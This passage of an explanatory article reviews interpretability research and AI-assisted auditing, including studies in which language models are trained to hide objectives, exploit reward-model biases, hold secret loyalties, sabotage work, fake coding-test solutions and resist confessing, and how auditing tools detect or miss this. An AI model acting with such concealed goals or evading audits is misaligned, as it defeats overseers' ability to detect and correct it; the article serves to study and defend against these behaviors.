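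The judge could use the labels to predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, when the comparison passages were random text. This shows that the labels contain information about what activates the neurons, but random text is an easy comparison. One neuron in the study responds to Colorado and, in a rare second role, to tornadoes. A random passage probably mentions neither, so the label "Colorado" would pass. The test would be unlikely to reveal that the label omits tornadoes, or to show whether the neuron also responds to Utah. If a neuron is rarely active, a judge with 95 percent accuracy can still be wrong most of the times it predicts activity in ordinary text.

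A harder test used the labels to stand in for the neurons. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions. The researchers simulated the neuron's strong activations from its label, token by token, and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

share recovered = damage repaired by the simulation / damage that could be repaired

The result was 73 percent. If removing a neuron did 10 units of damage and 8 of them could be repaired, the simulation would repair about 5.8.

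This is much better evidence than a correlation, because it weights mistakes by how much they hurt the model. But it doesn't show that the label explains what the neuron does. The simulation only has to supply the activation *a*, since the output direction *w* is already in the network. A label that described exactly when the neuron is active but not its effect could score very well.

Agents also used the labels to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That would be hard to do by accident, so the labels must capture something about what activates the neurons most strongly. But text written to fit the Colorado label wouldn't reveal the tornadoes either.

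The remaining test was of whether weak activations matter. For each token, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in a large part of the network, and the model's average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 percent. That's reassuring for anyone who wants to label neurons by their strong activations, but if weak activations mattered only for a dangerous behavior that appears in one text in a million, removing them would hardly change the average loss.

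*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a broader version of this worry. One of the original reasons for interpretability was to find harmful behavior that nobody expected, including in situations unlike the training data. Success on ordinary text may be weak evidence that a method can do this.

### An outside test of sparsity

Goodfire sells an agent for this kind of research, so it helps that others have started checking its results. Eighteen days after the study appeared, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported a test on 23 open models. The test used the same limit of a 2.9 percent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed for each token.

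| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Gemma 3, which fits Goodfire's claim. The number needed still rose because the larger Gemma has 36 times as many neurons. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, explaining one predicted word in the largest Gemma would involve 286,000 labels.

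Goodfire's figure of 7.8 percent also depends on which neurons it counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. One group is always on, and Goodfire left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included that group, Goodfire's rule kept about 18 percent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12 percent.

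In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent tidiness came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. The test hasn't covered this in Goodfire's model, where the router's choices depend much less on what the token is. None of this tests the 90 percent estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to examine next.

### Anthropic looks at what neurons contribute

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines three old objections to interpreting models through their neurons: single neurons respond to unrelated inputs, a concept's representation seems to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship program, looked at what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They tested their ideas by switching neurons off or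 moving their outputs to other layers.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of John's Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model toward writing "John". The old view would treat this neuron as a jumble because the two topics are unrelated. The neuron's automated label describes when it activates and doesn't mention John.

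In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Facts were spread out, since making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

The 1 percent figure is consistent with the old observation that neurons respond to unrelated texts, because it concerns what neurons contribute. It suggests that some of the poor scores in 2023 came from trying to explain what activates neurons instead of what they contribute. For example, the John neuron has a simple label, but a pipeline that reads only activating text would have trouble finding that label.

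SAEs may still be useful even if this is right. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks models probably compress many concepts into the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, but not into the neurons. She argues that the list needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that using superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, researchers could read a model's computing steps from its neurons and still need something like an SAE to read what those steps pass on.

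### Three critics and what answers them

Cammarata's essay drew a lot of excitement and some sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the objections of three well-known researchers.

Chris Potts of Stanford University reportedly thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. He has defended the field, however, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, partly by listing discoveries that led to better models. "Hunch" was a fair criticism of the language-model estimates in October, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The criticism is less fair now that Goodfire and Anthropic have published their experiments. It's still unclear whether clean neurons make the hard problems easier.

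Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His number and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be right, because knowing what a neuron is for is very different from knowing how hundreds of thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far, and says it's unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

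Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture for interpretability. His usual test is whether a technique beats simple alternatives at something useful, and neurons have had mixed results on it so far. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used labels, strongest activations and effects to select neurons related to harmful text. These neurons generally detected such text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. In steering, they did about as well as trained methods. Neurons are still useful when there are no labeled examples to train on, and using them avoids training a dictionary.

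### Correct labels for the wrong parts

One problem for delegation is that a pipeline can label thousands of features correctly without anyone learning whether they are the right features to label. Every label in an SAE catalog could be accurate, and most of the features could still disappear when somebody retrains the dictionary. Checking more labels wouldn't reveal this, because a person chooses the dictionary before the pipeline starts and the tests don't evaluate that choice.

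People have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found an image-model circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They published it as the example that introduced superposition. Cammarata now says they misread it, because no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons that was supposed to carry the car feature. It was the only such circuit they showed, and he knows of no second published example. An agent asked to label those dog neurons would have had no reason to question the theory, but an agent asked whether anything reads the combination could have run an experiment to find out.

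Such experiments now require few enough resources to run before labeling a whole catalog. An agent can train a second dictionary and count the features that recur, run the same analysis on a randomized network, and check whether a linear probe or a single neuron works just as well. Someone has to ask for these tests, or reward agents for finding that their own unit of analysis is bad. Rewarding label scores alone could even be counterproductive, as Ghosh and colleagues' varied training data was.

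If neurons turn out to be the better unit, replacing the old labels won't take much work, but finding the published claims that relied on the old features and working out which ones still hold will take much more.

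## Do the tools help agents find a known hidden problem?

Researchers can test interpretability tools without settling whether neurons or features are the right unit. They plant a problem in a model, called a model organism, have agents investigate it with and without a tool, and count how often each group finds the problem. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can mark each agent's answer right or wrong. This avoids a weakness of scoring labels for neurons or features, where a label can score well because the explainer and the judge share a mistake.

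Anthropic first tried this with people, in a blind exercise described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The subject model had learned from documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. To win, a team had to discover that the model was exploiting what it had learned about reward models, not just notice a symptom such as the chocolate. Three of the four teams won, and the fourth was the only one without access to the model's internals and training data.

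### Anthropic's auditing agents

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported results for an agent that played the same game and could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. A single agent won 13 percent of the time, and it often lost because it fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the win rate rose to 42 percent.

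Four independent attempts would include at least one success 1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43 percent of the time. If Anthropic combined many more than four attempts, either the agents tended to miss the same things or merging their findings lost some right answers.

Anthropic built two other agents. One writes tests for a behavior that researchers specify, and in 88 percent of runs its tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. The other holds hundreds of probing conversations and found seven of ten planted behaviors, though a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a person working with an auditing agent had identified all three models it had built to commit sabotage, and had wrongly flagged neither of two harmless models. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did, so this was an easier test.

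Anthropic said in 2025 that interpretability tools and data search were key to winning the original game, but the SAE its agents used had been trained on the same made-up documents as the subject model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that agents failed when they got an SAE trained without those documents. The successful SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

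### Fifty-six models with secrets

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They planted 14 behaviors, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, training four models for each behavior and 56 in total. Two of the four learned the behavior from example conversations and two from documents describing it. One model in each pair had tougher training against confessing. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each model 16 times with every set of tools and could submit ten guesses per run.

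With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behavior 35.5 percent of the time. With the best additional tool, it succeeded 58.0 percent of the time. In that tool, a helper model wrote varied text openings and the subject model continued them, without any examination of the subject model's internals. Two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 percent.

Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did less well. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but on models with tougher training against confessing, they lowered it by about 4 points. SAEs helped little on average but were useful in some cases. On one model with a hidden skepticism of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using chat, 8 using an SAE, and 15 using each of two behavioral tools.

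The behavioral tools' lead also depends on how the models learned their secrets. Having a model continue a piece of text works best on models trained on documents about themselves, presumably because it prompts them to reproduce those documents. On the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had the tougher training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group most resembles a model that picked up a bad goal by accident.

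### What the model says about itself

A tool that examines a model's internals is most valuable when the model's own explanation of its decisions is missing or false. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a rule that used one to four of ten facts. A third of the models also learned to explain the rule faithfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other facts, and a third learned no explanation.

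An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and predicted the model's decisions in 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage the agent got right.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
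| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features with labels | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| No agent, vote among fitting rules | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

A gradient measures how much the model's answer would change if part of the input changed slightly, and RelP, a related method, gives each fact a relevance score. Asking models to explain themselves worked best when their explanations were faithful. When they weren't, gradients and RelP helped by about 3 to 5 points, while SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain.

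The last row gives results for a simple program that finds possible rules that fit the ten decisions and takes a vote among them. With false explanations, it does about as well as RelP without any access to the model's internals, which makes even the gradient results look modest. However, the program was built to look for the right kind of rule, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

Zhong and colleagues then had Claude Code try to improve the investigating agent. It ran 78 experiments over about 25.5 hours, for around $600. Its best version scored 82.7 percent on the car decisions it had practiced on, compared with 80.7 percent for RelP, and 80.6 percent on other kinds of decision, compared with 79.2 percent. Most of these gains are within the margin of error. The coding agent combined existing methods and improved the instructions, but after more than 45 discarded attempts, including several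 with SAE features, it hadn't found a new source of information. The task had a clear score and cheap experiments, which should suit an agent well. There may have been little left to gain from ten examples.

### Tools that answer in words

An agent can question an activation oracle directly, without the labels it needs to use SAE features. The oracle is a language model trained to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it, such as "Is the model hiding a word?" According to the post *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the training set has about a million examples. Most of them ask the oracle to identify words just before or after the point where the activity was recorded.

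In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) reported that these oracles matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing tests. But a later paper, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, found that many of their answers were too vague to be proved wrong, and that they gave confident but made-up answers when questions demanded detail. An oracle can also seem to read a model's hidden state when it is only paraphrasing nearby text or guessing as any capable language model could.

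*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles, which were right on 17 to 65 percent of samples. The best sign that a free-text answer could be trusted was how often the oracle repeated it over twenty tries. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) improved the training, which made oracles considerably more convenient but only marginally more capable.

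Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), published in May 2026, doesn't need a question. One language model turns the subject model's activity *h* into a short text, and a second turns that text back into activity *ĥ*. Training reduces the average squared error

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

so the text has to carry enough information to rebuild the original activity. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation.

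The researchers also tested whether the model uses what the texts describe. Given a line of verse about grabbing a carrot, Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end the next line with "rabbit", according to the NLA's text. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in that text, converted it back into activity, and used the difference to steer the model. The verse changed as intended about half the time.

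The NLA's output includes made-up details, such as quotations that aren't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes more than specifics, especially themes that recur at several tokens.

The NLA produced the strongest positive result for an internal tool so far. In Anthropic's chocolate game, agents with an NLA found the root cause without access to the training data. Anthropic hadn't seen agents do this reliably with earlier tools. The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. SAEs trained on generic text helped in neither case. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the fictitious study, a plain search found the study almost at once and the NLA added nothing.

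This result comes from only one model organism, and the researchers had help that a real auditor wouldn't have. They trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, after deciding that the old rules gave too little.

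Anthropic has also used NLAs on problems it didn't plant. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's texts suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

### Problems nobody planted

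Most behavior that agents need to explain will, like the Russian answers, have a cause that nobody knows in advance. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to grade such investigations. Its pipeline, CHIVE, looks for odd behavior in ordinary conversations, then edits the prompt to see which changes make the behavior go away.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range of outputs for a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", only one answer in 30 was wrong, so the original names had caused most of the errors. An investigation like this costs about $2 in model fees and requires no access to the model's internals.

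The researchers turned the experiments into a test. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit and estimated the chance that the edit would substantially change the behavior. It could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE, but none of them helped. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, across a range of settings, the tools changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every difference was compatible with zero. The tools didn't help on a second subject model either, or when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

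The tools improved some answers. For the function above, the NLA's text included "between min and max", which pointed to the names as the source of the error. But misleading outputs canceled out such gains.

The behaviors in this test were fairly simple, and anyone could have found the answers by running the edits. Internal tools matter more when no clean edit exists, such as when a model may suspect it is being tested without saying so. In a blog post on the study, Karvonen and colleagues say the tools can still be valuable in such cases, but causal claims based on them should be treated as only suggestive. They note that most of the interpretability case studies in Anthropic's published model assessments don't show how much a reader could have worked out from the transcript alone.

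### Why a tool might not help

A null result can mean that the tool provides no new information, that the agent uses it badly, or that the problem was easy to find without it, and each possibility calls for a different experiment.

To find out whether the tool provides information, researchers can take the agent out and see whether a simple program can get the answer from the tool's output. Zhong and colleagues prove that a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

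√(*I* / 2),

where *I* is the information its output adds about the model's decision, measured in nats, beyond what the agent already has. If *I* is zero, even a perfect agent gains nothing. They then checked whether each tool's scores could separate the facts a model used from those it ignored. The gradient methods had an AUC above 0.79, while SAE scores were at about 0.50, no better than a coin toss. So in *Pando* the SAE output seems to have been uninformative, although some of the SAE scores relied on feature labels, and bad labels could have hidden a real signal.

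A tool can also fail to report information that is present in the model. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), researchers trained models to keep a word secret, then trained oracles on those models' activity. These oracles failed to report the word, even though an ordinary oracle could recover it from the same activity. Comparing two oracles in this way shows whether the failure comes from the tool.

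Researchers can test whether an agent is using a method badly by keeping the method the same and doing more of the work for the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When a helper model wrote the openings and collected the results, the agent's success rate rose from about 35 to 58 percent. The agent also struggled to use internal evidence. An SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong clue that the model was faking solutions to coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

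Poor use of the tools is less likely to explain Karvonen and colleagues' result. They rewrote the instructions, had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing the use of each tool, and on short conversations gave the predictor every NLA text at once, but none of these changes helped. They also found that the NLA's texts explicitly stated what caused the behavior for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed it. A more direct check would add a correct statement of the cause to the tool's output. If predictions then improved, that would show that the agent could use such evidence and that the tool had failed to supply it. It wouldn't settle whether the cause can be read from the model's activity, and some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

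Running the same agent without the tool tests whether a problem is easy to find from behavior, which is the simplest of the three to test. An even better test varies how much the behavior reveals while keeping the same kind of hidden rule, as Zhong and colleagues did with true and false explanations. Karvonen and colleagues tried another version by describing the behavior in four published NLA case studies, including the Russian answers, to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. In every case, both models included the NLA's explanation in their first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. People who knew the answers wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier, but the NLA's explanations evidently weren't hard to come up with.

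Planted problems can also be unusually easy to find with tools that inspect a model's internals. Narrow training often leaves a concept active in the model even when it appears nowhere in the prompt, so an agent can look for whatever seems out of place. In the randomNum case, the cause was two words already in the prompt, and nothing inside the model would have looked out of place.

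## How much research time is saved after review?

An investigation may cost only $2 in model fees but still take an expert an afternoon to check. AI can help a research group run more experiments, finish each one sooner, or get more accepted findings for each hour its researchers work. Only the last of these is a research speedup.

Suppose a researcher who studies features by hand runs five experiments a week and gets one finding that colleagues accept. With agents, the researcher runs 50 a week, and each takes a tenth as long. If most of the new results go unread and colleagues still accept one finding a week, the research isn't going any faster.

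Labs mostly publish activity figures, such as how long agents work and how many experiments each researcher runs, because those are easy to count. OpenAI expects its overall progress to lag behind such figures. As automation spreads, the tasks hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and slow the rest of the work.

### A formula that includes review

Let the time a researcher used to spend on a project be 1. If AI takes over a share *f* of the work and does it *s* times faster, and reviewing the AI's work adds *v*, then

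speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* + *v*).

Only the researcher's own time counts here. If an agent runs overnight, *f*/*s* is the time the researcher spends writing the instructions and dealing with interruptions.

Suppose the researcher delegates 70 percent of the work, the agent does it ten times faster, and review takes 20 percent of the original time. The project then takes 0.3 + 0.07 + 0.2 = 0.57 of the original time, a speedup of about 1.75. Without review, the speedup would be 2.7. The table shows other invented values of *v*, still with 70 percent of the work delegated.

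| Review time added (*v*) | Speedup if the agent is 10 times faster | Speedup if the agent takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 0.1 | 2.13 | 2.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

If review takes 20 percent of the original time, halving review time helps more than making the agent infinitely fast (a 2.13x speedup compared with 2.00x). A faster agent is therefore of limited use unless its work also becomes easier to check.

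The formula assumes that the reviewer accepts everything. If the reviewer accepts only a share *a* of the agent's attempts, and every rejected attempt costs as much time as an accepted one, the speedup is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + (*f*/*s* + *v*)/*a*).

If the researcher accepts one attempt in four, the project in the example takes 0.3 + 4 × 0.27 = 1.38 times as long as it did without AI. The researcher would need to accept about 39 percent of attempts to break even.

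The same calculation can be done in hours. If each review takes 2.2 hours and one output in four is good enough to accept, the researcher spends 8.8 hours on review for every accepted finding. This is also an illustration, because the acceptance rate is invented, and it is somewhat pessimistic, since many bad outputs are quick to reject. If each rejection took half an hour, the total would fall to 3.7 hours.

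Whether 8.8 hours is a lot depends on how long the finding would have taken by hand. It would be far too long for a single feature label, but it would save a lot of time on a circuit that would otherwise occupy several researchers for weeks, provided the review was good enough to trust.

### How long people take to check an agent's work

The 2.2-hour average comes from Bai and colleagues, who timed human experts reviewing 30 projects that their AI evaluator, MechEvalAgent, also reviewed. Review times differed widely between kinds of project. The table also includes the time that experts in Kim and colleagues' study spent on a single judgment about a label.

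| What the expert reviewed | Average time |
|---|---|
| A feature's label | About 1 minute |
| An agent's replication of a known result | 1.0 hours |
| An agent's answer to an open question | 2.3 hours |
| A human-written code repository | 3.35 hours |

The average for the 20 projects that agents produced was about 1.65 hours. But open questions are closer to the research that people want to delegate, and they would take 9.2 hours of review per finding at an acceptance rate of one in four.

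These reviews were more thorough than ordinary peer review, because the experts had to rerun the code and test whether the finding held on new models or data. But they worked from a fixed checklist and didn't have to decide whether a finding was new or worth having. They still missed problems, including one agent's error of calculating its result on only the first 20 examples.

The human repositories took longest to review because they had more code and more complicated documentation. As agents take on bigger projects, reviewing their work will probably take longer for the same reason. Better agents should make fewer mistakes, but reviewers can't skip checking until there is good evidence that they do.

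Using agents also creates work besides review. Goodfire found that its researchers had to spend more of their time planning, writing down their reasoning, supervising agents and collecting the background information that agents need. Much of that information was in chat threads or in researchers' memories of ideas that had already failed. In the formula, this time belongs in *f*/*s*, so an agent that runs a hundred times faster than a person could easily be only five times faster to use.

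Better records can reduce the work of review. When Goodfire's agents used ordinary scripts, they left near-duplicate files with names like "run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py", and a reviewer had to work out which one had produced the result. Goodfire now has each agent keep its code, results and notes in one notebook with a date and a descriptive name. Goodfire says it needs these organized records to run more experiments because human verification is the main bottleneck.

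### Validation debt

Goodfire uses the term "validation debt" for work that agents have finished and nobody has checked. It describes the debt from software as deep, because people end up depending on agents to maintain the code, and the debt from experiments as shallow.

Unreviewed experiments can pile up quickly. Goodfire's individual subscription for Silico covers at most ten experiments a week. If each took 2.3 hours to review, a subscriber who ran all ten would need 23 hours a week to keep up. With only ten hours a week for review, the backlog would reach almost 300 experiments in a year. Many of Silico's experiments are probably smaller than the projects Bai and colleagues studied, so the real backlog could be much smaller.

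A backlog of unreviewed experiments does little harm beyond wasted computing if the experiments are unrelated, but it does more when one depends on another. Goodfire says that researchers often start several follow-ups proposed by the model in parallel, right after a first experiment succeeds. If nobody has checked the first result, a coding error in it can invalidate all the others. Someone who wants to rely on the last result in a chain of five has to review all five, which takes 11.5 hours at 2.3 hours each.

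The order of review matters as well as the amount. It makes sense to check a result before other work builds on it, and to leave dead ends unreviewed until somebody wants to use them. If little work depends on the unreviewed results, that is a good reason to let agents explore, but a much weaker reason to count what they find as research output.

### Trials with and without AI

No published study seems to measure how quickly interpretability researchers produce accepted findings with and without agents. Balsam has said that Goodfire's research sped up after it adopted its own agent, but that is an impression from the company that sells the agent.

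Such impressions can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial run in the first half of 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced software developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent of their time.

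The developers in this trial mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the trial does not describe AI in general, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. It is still good evidence that people misjudge how much time AI saves them.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), a speedup of about 1.2 times. The new recruits took an estimated 4 percent less time (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since both intervals include zero.

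METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

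A trial with interpretability researchers would probably have the same trouble finding people willing to work without agents. One solution is to give everyone the same task and vary only the AI they use. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

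This is the closest measurement to what we need, but it compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves compared with using no AI. The task was also very easy to check, because anyone can time a script. In an interpretability version, participants might explain the same circuit and independent reviewers might test the explanations, with the reviewers' hours included in the total time.

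Surveys cover more kinds of work but depend on people's impressions. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. On three questions about the value of the work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. Building one in ten minutes instead of two days counts as a huge gain in speed, even if the project hardly needed a dashboard.

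Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who know the research on overestimation, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents said AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable on two or more measures. METR could find public results from two of the seven and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

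The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on using agents to update old scientific programs. The agents could modernize and speed up the software, but much of the human effort moved from writing code to verifying results. Those researchers could compare the new program with the old one, but someone explaining a circuit for the first time has no earlier explanation to compare with.

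### The acceleration at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI speeds up a whole research organization comes from Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

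*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that progress is 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as before, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

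This estimate is better evidence than a count of experiments because it measures results. Models improved faster even with the time Anthropic's researchers spent reviewing agents' work. But the estimate covers tasks with clear answers, where researchers can run a benchmark to see whether a change improved the model. Interpretability has no score as trustworthy as that. Anthropic's computing power was also growing, so the estimate doesn't measure findings per researcher-hour.

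Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

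METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was redacted. Outsiders therefore can't see how METR reached that view or how much it considered the time people spend checking results.

Anthropic has also published the amount of code its staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, tried to work out what this implies for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model puts the gain in research output at

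8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

Kwa's own central guess is about 2.5.

This is more optimistic than the formula above, which would cap the speedup at 2 if AI took over half the work. The formula assumes that researchers do the same mix of work as before, while in Kwa's model they can do more of whatever now takes less time. With a fixed mix, Anthropic's code output couldn't have more than doubled, so the mix must have changed. An interpretability researcher could similarly test a feature on 200 near misses instead of four and get a more reliable finding in the same time.

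But the extra code may be worth much less than the old code. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and Kwa describes colleagues redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Kwa also points out that if coding becomes fast enough, researchers may not have time to read any of it. Some of the measured gain would then be validation debt.

Anthropic's own figures vary widely with what they measure. In a March 2026 staff survey, the median respondent reported producing four times as much with AI. In April, the company said that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace of progress, and that the gains were mainly in engineering rather than research judgment. Both could be true, since overall progress also depends on computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the survey figure and asks Anthropic for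 its own estimate on a precisely defined measure. METR (2026) raised similar objections to an earlier Anthropic survey, including its small sample and the framing of its questions.

### Whether AI reviewers reduce the load

MechEvalAgent usually reviews an agent's project in under 30 minutes, without any human time. It missed 20 of the 87 problems that human experts found, so people can't rely on its verdict yet. If they could, the human review time in the formula would be almost zero.

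An AI reviewer could still help by screening out bad work before a person sees it. In an invented example, agents produce 100 outputs, of which 25 are sound, and the AI reviewer rejects 60 of the 75 bad ones and 5 of the good ones. A person then reviews the remaining 35 at 2.2 hours each and accepts 20. That takes 77 hours, or 3.9 hours per accepted finding, compared with 8.8 if the person reviewed all 100 outputs. If the person also spent 20 minutes checking each rejected output, found the five good ones and reviewed them fully, the figure would rise to 4.4 hours, still half the time needed without AI review.

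The saving depends on a person still reviewing the outputs that pass. If the group accepted all 35 outputs without review, 15 of its findings would be wrong.

Screening also requires a rule for which failures justify rejecting a project. Nearly every project in Bai and colleagues' study failed some check, often a minor one, so rejecting all of those would leave almost none. MechEvalAgent reported about four problems per project, counting only those the experts had also found and the 51 it added. Someone has to decide which of these problems matter, although that is much quicker than finding them.

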